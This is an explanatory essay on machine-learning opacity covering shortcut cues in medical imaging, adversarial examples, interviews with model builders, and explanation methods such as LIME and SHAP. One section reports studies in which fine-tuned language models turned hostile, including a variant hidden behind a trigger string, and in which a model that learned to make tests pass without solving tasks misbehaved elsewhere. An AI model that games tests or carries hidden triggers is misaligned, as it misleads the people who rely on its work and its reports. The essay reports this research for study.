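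Later studies have also helped explain how models predict race from medical images. Sutariya and Petersen cite one group that predicted race using only the number of pixels at each brightness level, and another that traced much of the ability to predict race to technical settings such as the patient's position. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound at several institutions, but predicted race less well and lost accuracy when moved to another institution. Its experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that models predicted race very accurately from heart MRI scans, relying mostly on features outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and flaws in the image.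 No single cue is likely to explain all these results.

Builders can reduce some of the information that reveals a patient's race without knowing exactly what it is. Sutariya and Petersen cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs. On images from another hospital system, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed (0.742 to 0.738). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696. On images from the original hospital, neither method changed the AUC for race much. The effect of cropping is small, and the network was an older design.

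Some newer medical models learn from images paired with text and can assess conditions they weren't specifically trained on. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested one on five chest X-ray datasets from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. Its internal layers also carried more information about race than radiologists could extract from the images. Together, these findings suggest that the model may have used racial information as a shortcut, but they don't prove that the information caused the missed diagnoses.

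MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) quotes Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers behind a related study, who advises training models on your own data whenever you have enough. Following this advice would have avoided the difference between Mount Sinai and Indiana, but not the one between Mount Sinai's own departments.

### Eight years without gorillas

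A builder who discovers a wrong rule may have to choose between repairing it and hiding its results. After its photo software labelled Black people "gorilla" in 2015, Google hid the results by withdrawing the label. In 2018, *Wired* magazine tested the software with 40,000 pictures, many of animals. The software found pandas and poodles, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". *The New York Times* ran a similar test in 2023, and the software still found no gorillas.

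By then Google had had eight years to retrain its networks on better data. A spokesman told the *Times* that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm. This suggests that Google may have corrected the learned category but been unable to show with enough confidence that the network no longer made the mistake.

When a single error is intolerable, a company may give up the category altogether, because testing cannot show that the error will never occur. If testers check 10,000 photos of people and find no error, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million photos would still produce about 30,000 insulting labels. Deleting the word prevents all of them, and a builder can verify the deletion by reading one list.

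### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see shortcuts such as tags and textures, but a classifier's answer can also change when somebody alters an image too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a network that labelled a picture "panda" with 58% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99% confidence after a tiny, calculated change to the picture's pixels.

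In a weighted sum, many small changes can combine to have a large effect. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the threshold is zero. An image scores −1. Someone raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. No single change is visible on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but together they add 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 to the score, which rises to +1 and crosses the threshold.

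In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) dispute the view of many researchers that these failures were errors, which occurred because the network had fitted noise or had never seen images of that kind. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. If y is +1 for one category and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when y × f is positive on average, so it tends to point to the right category. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent has altered the images within a small limit. Some features may be useful without being robust, and training a network only for accuracy does nothing to exclude them.

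To test this, the researchers took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one invisibly until a network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen category. Then they relabelled the photo to match. To a person, the result was a collection of mislabelled pictures, such as a dog marked "cat". They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all the photos in a category received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on this version was still right 44% of the time, and only the invisible alterations could have taught it the correct categories.

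The experiment makes it difficult to treat all adversarial examples as noise, but it doesn't show that we can learn much about dogs from the invisible patterns. The metal tokens at Mount Sinai were also real and predictive, as long as the test images came from the same hospitals. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features were useful to networks trained with labels but much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Robust features transferred better to those other methods.

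The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that the patterns models detect but people can't see could be artefacts, products of the way networks process images, rather than simply errors or discoveries. Artefacts can still be informative. A lens flare is not an object in the photographed scene, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was. Without comparable knowledge of networks, scientists can't tell which of these patterns deserve study.

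Whether a learned rule is wrong depends on what the builder wants. If the builder of the dog classifier only wants correct labels on similar photos, a dependable pattern works well for her, even if people can't see it. The same pattern is a fault if she wants a category that people can check, or one that tiny changes to a photo can't subvert. She may not decide which she wants until someone shows her an altered picture.

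### Skin lesions and faces

The examples so far suggest that a model's evidence can be more of a problem than its complexity. Emily Sullivan (2022) develops a version of this idea in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that the main obstacle to scientists using an opaque model to understand a phenomenon is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

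Sullivan contrasts two image classifiers. One, by Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), distinguishes cancerous from harmless skin lesions about as well as 21 dermatologists did. Nobody can follow its rule in detail, but medicine already has extensive evidence linking a lesion's appearance to disease, and a laboratory can confirm a diagnosis by examining tissue. She therefore thinks the model can contribute to understanding despite its opacity.

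The other classifier, by Wang and Kosinski (2018), estimated sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. For women, the figure was 71%. Wang and Kosinski considered the results consistent with a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. The network was no more opaque than the skin classifier, but there was little independent evidence for the link it was supposed to reveal.

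Other links could explain the same accuracy. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) surveyed 8,000 Americans for their essay *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They found that gay and straight respondents differed in whether they had glasses, make-up or facial hair. They also noted that the angle of a self-portrait changes the apparent shape of a jaw or forehead. A model that relied on these cues would have learned how people present themselves on a dating site.

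Sullivan's contrast explains why a high score supports one conclusion and not the other. But general evidence about a phenomenon doesn't guarantee that a particular model relies on that phenomenon. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion with a surgical marker. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a commercially available melanoma classifier on the same lesions with and without the marks. It correctly cleared 84% of the harmless lesions when the skin was unmarked, but only 46% when it was marked. The link between a lesion's appearance and cancer was as well supported as before, but evidence that this classifier relied on the lesion was missing.

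Sullivan could reply that this too is link uncertainty, and that Winkler and colleagues reduced it with an experiment, without examining the network's internal workings. This is a good reply for known cues. But researchers have to think of a cue, such as a surgical mark, before they can test for it, and an opaque model gives them little help in thinking of others. So opacity still limits understanding indirectly, by making it harder to find out which link needs evidence.

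### A narrow lesson learned too widely

In all these cases the model used an unintended cue within the task its builders set. A model can also learn the task and change its behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples that concerned only programming. In each example, the user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

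The researchers then asked the model questions on other subjects. It sometimes said that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were harmful or hostile, compared with none from the original model. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The 20% figure therefore applies to questions that bring out the behaviour, and most answers remained normal.

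Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code for users who said they needed it for a computer security class. The flaws can't be the whole explanation, since the class version contained the same ones. One interpretation is that the original examples fitted two rules equally well, "put flaws in code" and "act against the user", just as a collection with no unusual photos fits both a rule based on shape and a rule based on ground, and that the request for teaching material ruled out the second.

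Ordinary testing could miss such a change. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a particular string of characters. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the string was present, but almost none when it was absent. A builder who didn't know the string would have had little chance of finding the problem by asking the model questions.

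Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) recall in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the result greatly surprised experts surveyed before publication. The researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice instead of code, and in much smaller models. Others have since linked the effect to particular internal features.

Builders have also found that changing the instructions used in training can narrow what a model learns from being rewarded for the same behaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem, and then misbehaved in other settings too. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model was still rewarded for cheating and still learned to do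 it, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

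## What builders know about their own models: interviews and fieldwork

Social scientists have interviewed builders and watched them work to find out what they know about their models. Much of this research is about finance. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews from fieldwork between late 2017 and late 2020. Forty-five of the interviewees were applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk management.

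One team worked at a clearing bank, which settles trades between buyers and sellers and finances its clients' positions. The team worried that a client's automatic trading program might malfunction, so it built a neural network to flag unusual patterns in the transactions, about four million a day on the local exchange alone. The head of the team gave the example of a client that normally trades once a second and suddenly sends ten thousand transactions in one second. He would then phone the client and ask whether something was wrong. The team didn't need to know exactly why the network had flagged the pattern, because the client could explain what had happened.

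Hansen and Borch use the term "critical model uncertainty" for the inability to explain how and why a model reaches its predictions. They argue that trading firms adopt machine learning to reduce their uncertainty about the market, but acquire this second kind of uncertainty in the process.

### The best model they had ever built

A developer at a large British hedge fund told the researchers about a model that had done well in ten years of backtests (trial runs on past market data). Senior managers refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. The developer thought this was a shame, since it was the best model the team had ever built. Hansen and Borch also cite press reports that the investment companies MAN Group and BlackRock shelved models they found too opaque.

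The managers' refusal is defensible because a model can make a profit ten years in a row by chance. If a team tries 1,000 models with no predictive ability, and each has an even chance of making a profit in any given year, then each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making a profit in all ten years. The team can therefore expect about one model to have a perfect record, so the managers need to know how many others it discarded. An explanation of why the model makes money would give them a separate reason to expect it to keep doing so.

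Twelve of the 45 interviewees raised the related problem of overfitting, in which a model treats accidents of its training data as lasting patterns. Hansen and Borch report that this worry led many traders and quants (analysts who build mathematical trading models) to prefer simpler models. In *The virtue of simplicity*, which examines that preference through fieldwork, Hansen (2020) found that quants often appealed to Ockham's razor, the principle of not adding anything unnecessary. They also spoke of having a "feel" for a model, meaning that they grasped its basic logic and could interpret its output, without necessarily being able to account for every detail. This is close to the pragmatic understanding that Stein and Raidl borrow from Lenhard.

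Deadlines also limit how much builders learn about their models. At a London conference in 2018, Hansen heard someone ask a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank why his team had run so few tests on its model. He answered, "because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

Some of the firms Hansen and Borch studied had committed entirely to complex models, so not all firms prefer simplicity. Interviewees may also overstate their caution to a sociologist. The hedge fund's decision to reject a model is better evidence than a stated preference, because the fund gave up an apparent profit.

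### Working without the rule

Builders outside finance have developed similar ways of working. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as healthcare, banking and social media. They recruited through acquaintances and looked for people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to communicate their models' results to others. The sample therefore probably has a larger share of people who care about understanding models than the industry as a whole.

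These builders commonly assembled test cases where they knew what the model should do, and searched for unusual cases it might get wrong. They often needed help from people who knew the subject. A doctor working on a model that predicts patients' deaths said that high accuracy was not enough, because the team also had to prevent catastrophic errors such as failing to treat a critically ill patient.

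Builders also ranked input features by their importance to the model. One consultant found the top features were usually unsurprising, and anything new tended to appear around the fifth or sixth. Many builders compared successive versions of a model, often on the same data so that any change in results would come from the new settings. They said they lacked established methods for these comparisons.

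After a model goes into use, the team has to watch for errors and trace their causes, which may lie outside the model. An engineer described asking a colleague to check a model's settings before adding it to a larger system. The colleague said to reuse the previous settings. When something then went wrong, it was hard to tell whether the fault was in the model or in the software around it.

In heavily regulated industries, some builders write a "model white paper" with auditors early in a project, explaining what each input feature means and why using the whole set shouldn't break the law. These builders can justify their inputs before they have a model, but they don't yet know how training will combine them.

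Nearly all the interviewees also wanted explanations to help them gain trust, and many said that persuading colleagues often came first. A few implied that an explanation could reassure people simply by suggesting diligence, whether or not it explained a given decision. Explanations used this way may make colleagues more confident in a model without helping anyone understand it better.

For *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) spent a month observing work in a leading university laboratory in North America, interviewed its researchers, and followed its papers and talks for about a year. The laboratory worked mainly on reconstructing and generating three-dimensional scenes rather than sorting cases into categories, but it used the same kinds of trained network.

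The researchers watched graphs of the loss during training, inspected the images that a model produced, and removed parts of the model to see what changed. One told Engdahl that some experiments clarified how the "black box" behaved, "but not necessarily why it works". They needed to understand the model well enough to decide what to try next.

In one project, researchers wanted a user to type "find the red chair" and see the chair highlighted in a reconstructed room. They used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, but it described a close-up of a coffee cup differently from a wider view of the table. So they ran CLIP at several levels of zoom and used the most relevant result for each part of the scene, which one of them called a "brute force" solution. To find it, they had to know that CLIP's results depended on scale, but they didn't need to know how its layers produced those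 results.

Much of this knowledge never appears in published papers. The researchers spoke of "tricks", such as lowering the learning rate for a large scene or regularly saving a copy of the model in case training became unstable. They learned these from one another and from notes that accompany shared code. They called less respectable fixes "hacks", though they could disagree about whether a particular fix was a hack or a trick.

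Even experts could be unsure which parts of a result came from the model. At one meeting, a scientist asked whether an S-shaped movement in a generated animation came from the training data or was something the model had learned to generate. The researcher presenting it said it was neither, as far as anyone knew, because they had written the movement by hand and had not checked whether it was in the data.

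Engdahl argues that opacity is a normal condition of science. Chemists and sociologists have long studied things they can only partly observe, and he regards earlier computing, with its hand-written programs whose rules anybody could trace, as the exception. His argument is a good account of how a laboratory makes progress without understanding its models, but it is less reassuring when applied to a bank, which has to accept or refuse an applicant before the research is finished.

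### Stories in place of causes

For *The end of theory?*, Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026) interviewed 22 finance professionals and spent 75 hours observing industry conferences and exhibitions. They focus on "causal ignorance", or not knowing what causes what, and argue that tools for explaining models don't remove it. Several interviewees disagreed and said they had dealt with the problem by using such tools.

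One interviewee described models that predict whether a borrower will default. The explanation given to a rejected applicant might list "length of employment" as a factor without indicating whether she had been in her job too long or not long enough. A long time in the job might suggest that she was unlikely to get a rise, while a short time might suggest that her employer could soon dismiss her.

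Svetlova and Arnoldi's term covers two gaps in a builder's knowledge, which she would close in different ways. She can find out how the model treats length of employment, at least for one applicant, by changing the figure and running the application again. But she needs evidence about borrowers to find out whether a longer time in a job makes people more likely to repay, and even a complete description of the model might not give her that evidence.

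People often fill the second gap with a story. One interviewee said that after a data-driven analysis, people could take "whatever economic intuition story they want from the results". Such a story may be true, but people learn little from it if they would have found an equally plausible one for the opposite result. Kotliar's interviewees did something similar when they named clusters that an algorithm had already formed.

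Other firms overrode outputs that their staff distrusted, or restricted what the model could decide. A bank employee said his division had tried to build AI models for credit decisions, then abandoned them and returned to written rules. It planned to use AI for the simplest cases and leave the complicated ones to people. Some firms still relied on established financial theory, for example by choosing factors that theorists had already linked to share prices and using AI only to group them.

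Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied one trading firm's attempt to explain the predictions of its own deep neural network. They describe this as a form of "human–machine companionship", comparable to companionship between species. It had anthropomorphic elements, in which people think of a machine in human terms, and technomorphic ones, in which they think in the machine's terms. Staff may well become familiar with a network this way, but that doesn't show that their explanations are correct, and other firms may work differently.

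Svetlova and Arnoldi also cite a 2024 Bank of England survey in which about 75% of financial companies said they used AI. Only 34% of firms claimed a "complete understanding" of the AI they used, while 46% reported a "partial understanding". The firms assessed themselves, and the interviews suggest that the 34% may be too high. A firm might claim complete understanding because it knows a model's purpose, data and basic logic, even if nobody there could state the rule it applies.

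### Mathematics or organisation

Social scientists disagree about where this ignorance comes from. Hansen and Borch attribute much of it to the model itself, as does Burrell, who describes a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. If they are right, the hedge fund's developers could not explain their model because of what training produced. Other researchers put more weight on the people around the model and how organisations divide their work.

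In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, the anthropologist Seaver describes a programmer called Brad at Whisper, a music recommendation company. Brad adjusts how much tempo, popularity and other features affect the choice of songs, then listens to the result. If he likes it, he asks a teammate to listen, then the whole team, the rest of the company and small groups of users. If users listen less, the product manager can reverse the change. Seaver concludes that algorithms are collections of human choices and practices, and he advises anyone who can't see a human in the loop to "look for a bigger loop". He includes algorithms that use machine learning, since people still choose the data and the acceptable level of error.

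Brad's work shows that people can control a system by repeatedly adjusting it, but not that they understand its rule. If Brad could predict the songs from the settings, he would have less need to listen. Similarly, Seaver is right that people, not an autonomous algorithm, removed the "gorilla" tag from Google's photo software within about a day of a user's complaint, but they could do that without understanding the network.

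Seaver has also criticised researchers who study algorithms only from outside, arguing that people who treat the inside of an algorithm as unknowable help to make it a black box (quoted in Carrigan, 2019, *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*). This is a fair warning to auditors who never ask to meet the builders, but outside tests can reveal things that builders don't know. For example, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-ray images and found that Covid-19 models were using letters on the X-rays as a shortcut. Interviews could not have revealed this if the builders hadn't noticed the letters.

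The clearest evidence for an organisational source of opacity comes from systems that involve no training. In *Organizational Ignorance*, Lange (2016) studied high-frequency trading, in which firms use fast programs to make large numbers of trades each day. She observed five firms, for between a few hours and six weeks each, and drew on 82 interviews with traders and others in the industry. Programmers wrote the trading rules by hand, yet traders at their own screens often answered her questions with "That I don't know".

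The fastest trading firms deliberately restricted what their staff knew about strategies, fearing that an employee could take a valuable one to a competitor. A trader would devise a strategy, and several developers would each write a part of it without seeing the whole. One trader compared the work to doing a jigsaw with no picture. The arrangement also made it hard for colleagues to learn from one another. A separate team set price limits and a maximum loss at which the system would stop trading, so a firm could limit the damage from a strategy that few of its staff understood.

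Lange's firms and the hedge fund need different remedies. If a high-frequency firm gave one competent programmer all of its code and enough time, she should be able to work out what the system does, so the firm's opacity is remediable in Pasquale's sense. The hedge fund's developers already had their whole model and still couldn't explain its predictions. Organisations can create opacity without machine learning, but reorganising a firm won't necessarily make a trained network understandable. Both problems may occur together in a large bank. Svetlova and Arnoldi found that one investment bank kept its AI developers in a separate unit from its quants. The developers knew little financial theory and the quants knew little about the networks, so neither group could easily judge whether a learned pattern made economic sense.

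*The ethnographer and the algorithm* (Christin, 2020) proposes three ways to study algorithms through the settings where they are used. A researcher can follow what changes when software, people and institutions interact, which Christin calls refraction. She can also compare several algorithms to see what is distinctive about each, or use an algorithm to help collect material for her fieldwork. At the bank that refused the loan, a researcher using the first method might find that one branch treats a score of 0.38 as final while another asks for more documents. The network's weights don't record that difference, although the applicant may care about it more than about the network. But this fieldwork wouldn't explain why the network produced 0.38.

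### "Nobody understands it" as an excuse

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford (2020) argue that a company may benefit from saying that nobody understands its model. They criticise descriptions of deep learning as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, yet able to detect patterns in people with unprecedented accuracy. Builders who talk this way can take credit for a system's power while avoiding responsibility for what it does.

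The fieldwork gives this charge some support. A developer of AI trading software told Svetlova and Arnoldi, somewhat sarcastically, that if such products complied with regulations, many traders would have the excuse they needed to rely on them heavily. Lange suggests that a firm might divide up knowledge partly because nobody can hold a person accountable for something she doesn't know. But one of Lange's informants said that dividing up the work makes people easier to hold accountable, because managers who assign each part of the code to a particular person can tell who was responsible when something fails, even if they don't know the details of that person's work.

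A defender of the builders can reply that their ignorance is often real, and that admitting it doesn't have to be an excuse. The hedge fund's managers treated their ignorance as a reason not to trade. A builder who hid her ignorance would mislead people more than one who admitted it. Engdahl's researchers also didn't treat their models as magical, since they tried to find out which component had caused a strange output.

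The reply rebuts the claim that builders only pretend not to understand. It doesn't excuse a company that admits its ignorance and then uses the model without another reason to trust it, such as test results or limits on what the model can decide. Campolo and Crawford's criticism is strongest when a company also promotes the model as unusually accurate, because the company is then asking customers to rely on something it says it can't explain.

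### Statements from AI companies

Some companies that build large language models have been open about how little they understand them. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) that it did not understand how its models do most of the things they do. Its method for examining the models captured only a fraction of their computation, even on short, simple prompts. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn this and are right to be concerned. He called the lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Engdahl's comparison with other sciences suggests a less dramatic view, although few sciences have made such wide use of things they understood so poorly.

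OpenAI similarly admitted in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Sparse Circuits* (November 2025) that its researchers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, and that no human can easily decipher the resulting web of connections. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The company acknowledged that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of a model's character will probably not fit the description. A model's character can thus differ from what its builders intended, as a learned category can, but on a much larger scale.

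A company can make its product seem more powerful by calling it mysterious, so these statements deserve some of the suspicion that Campolo and Crawford recommend. But three of them accompany or call for research meant to reduce the ignorance, and Anthropic's remark about capturing a fraction of the computation concerns a published method that other researchers can examine. The hedge fund's managers had promised to withhold their models until they could explain them, but no company made that promise in any of the four statements.

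## Explaining single decisions, or using simpler models

The managers who shelved the hedge fund's best model wanted someone to explain its predictions before they used it. A builder facing that demand can keep the model and use a separate method to explain its outputs, which is called post-hoc explanation. Or she can train an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole rule.

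### A simple formula for one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that can explain a single output of any trained classifier without using the classifier's weights. To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and has the classifier score each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and gives the words' weights as the explanation. For an image, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

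LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). Here f is the classifier, πₓ weights the altered copies by their closeness to the case x, L measures how badly g matches f on those weighted copies, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but for one post LIME identified "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as important to the prediction, though these words have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism category. Removing the message headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

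The method's inventors acknowledge two ways it can fail. If the classifier's scores are strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit them well, though the builder can measure the fit and report it. An explanation is also limited to the components it is built from. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of image patches won't reveal this, because the tint is in every patch.

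### Dividing a score among the features

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and the output for one case among the input features. It uses a formula from game theory, devised by Lloyd Shapley to share a team's winnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

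F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula gives the average change in expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

Suppose the bank's network used only work history and debt. The average estimate across all applicants is 0.60. It falls to 0.55 when only this applicant's work history is known, to 0.50 when only her debt is known, and to 0.38 when both are.

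| Order of revealing | Change due to work history | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Work history, then debt | 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 | 0.38 − 0.55 = −0.17 |
| Debt, then work history | 0.38 − 0.50 = −0.12 | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.085 | −0.135 |

The two values add up to −0.22, the change from 0.60 to 0.38. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley's formula is the only way to divide up the score that meets three conditions. The values must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or third condition.

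The network's real forty features give about 1.1 trillion sets to consider. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Software therefore approximates them, often by treating the features as independent. To estimate what the applicant's age contributes, it may fill in her other details from randomly chosen people, and so run the network on a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience.

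### The smallest change that flips the decision

The applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how the 0.38 breaks down. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving such people a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Formally, it is the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) among all inputs for which f(x′) differs from f(x). For example, the bank might tell her that with four years in her job instead of one, her estimate would have been 0.51 and she would have got the loan.

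The bank can check that statement by running the network again. But paying off $3,000 of debt might also have been enough, and which change counts as smaller depends on how many dollars of debt the builder treats as equal to a year of work. The same kind of choice determined how the shop's four customers were grouped. The smallest change may also be one the applicant can't make, such as being ten years younger.

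### One review, three explanations

These methods can give very different accounts of the same decision. The complaint detector described earlier outputs 1 when a review contains only one of the words "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise, so it gives 0 to a review containing "not bad". Keeping or removing each of the two words produces only four versions of the review, so a reader can work out the explanations by hand.

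| Method | Result for "not" | Result for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with a review containing neither word | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, with all four versions counted equally | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, with a version's weight divided by ten for each deleted word | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Counterfactual | Deleting it makes the review a complaint | Deleting it makes the review a complaint |

SHAP gives each word a value of zero because it averages the word's effect over both orders, and a word raises the output by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second. A reader who saw only the SHAP values might conclude that neither word mattered, although deleting either one would reverse the decision.

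A defender of the methods could reply that all four rows are correct because they answer different questions. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for a case and its baseline output among the features, and here the two outputs are the same, so there is no difference to divide. The counterfactual describes what one edit would do. LIME describes how the score changes in a neighbourhood of the case, and the two LIME rows use neighbourhoods of different sizes.

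The reply is right, and it also applies to models that people can read. In the six-weight review classifier, the sample review's two negative words lower the score by 10. If the average review also has two, their SHAP value is −5 × (2 − 2) = 0. But an explanation is only useful to someone who knows which question it answers. And when two settings of LIME disagree, the builder has to choose a neighbourhood width, often without a strong reason for any particular one.

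Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues studied such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). One of their measures is the share of top features that two methods have in common, so two lists of five features with two in common would score 0.4. They found that methods often gave conflicting explanations on real data, and that data scientists tended to choose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. LIME can also explain the same decision differently from one run to the next, because it draws its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

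Some explanations of how a model classifies images reveal little or nothing about what it learned. A saliency map shades the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely. Maps from some methods did change, but those from others, including guided backpropagation, stayed much the same and resembled the output of a program that traces edges in a picture. A builder who saw a dog's outline in such a map could take it as evidence that her network had found the dog, even though the outline came from the photograph.

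A dishonest builder can also exploit the unrealistic cases that LIME and SHAP rely on. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier can detect these artificial inputs and treat them differently from real ones. Baghele (2021) describes their German credit example in *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*. The tools could rank loan payments relative to income as the most important feature when the classifier was using gender. Changing only the gender in real applicants' records would be a better test, provided the classifier still treated the altered records as real.

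Baghele also describes a study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani of a model that used race and gender to decide on bail. People didn't trust the model without explanations, but they did when they saw explanations that closely matched its outputs and didn't reveal its use of race and gender.

### How data scientists used the tools

Accurate explanations can also mislead people who read them too quickly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. It was trained on American census data that the researchers had deliberately damaged. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model treated being 38 as strong evidence of a high income. Five participants used SHAP to explore a model, and the other six had an interpretable model that came with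 charts of its rule.

Four of the eleven participants noticed something odd about age 38. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38, couldn't explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense". Some said they trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness favourably. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant.

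The survey participants couldn't explore the data, and their decisions had no consequences, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. More experienced participants also gave lower readiness ratings. But in a smaller study at ING, a Dutch bank, Baghele also found that data scientists sometimes relied on intuition when a chart was unclear. Some wanted to talk to colleagues in other roles before trusting an explanation.

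The results only partly support using interpretable models. People who had the interpretable model read their charts more accurately than those who had SHAP, but they too missed planted problems and were willing to use the model. As in the experiment on apartment prices, people could see the rule and still fail to notice that something was wrong.

### Rudin's case for simpler models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that builders should not rely on post-hoc explanations where mistakes can seriously harm people. She points out that an explanation cannot agree with the original model in every case, because it would then be equivalent to the model and the builder could throw the original away. A simple stand-in that agrees with the bank's network on about 90% of applicants misrepresents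 the network's decision for the other 10%.

Lundberg and Lee partly share this view. They write that a simple model is its own best explanation and that a complex one needs an approximation to explain it. The point applies well to LIME and other stand-in models, but not to a counterfactual that the bank has checked, which is true of the network, though only for one input.

Rudin next argues that an accurate explanation can still leave out too much. A saliency map may correctly show that a network used a dog's head in a photo, but not what it detected there, and the map for a wrong label can look much the same as the map for the right one. She adds that complicated models lead to mistakes in practice. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, relies on a long questionnaire, and a typing error in one answer can change a defendant's score without anyone noticing.

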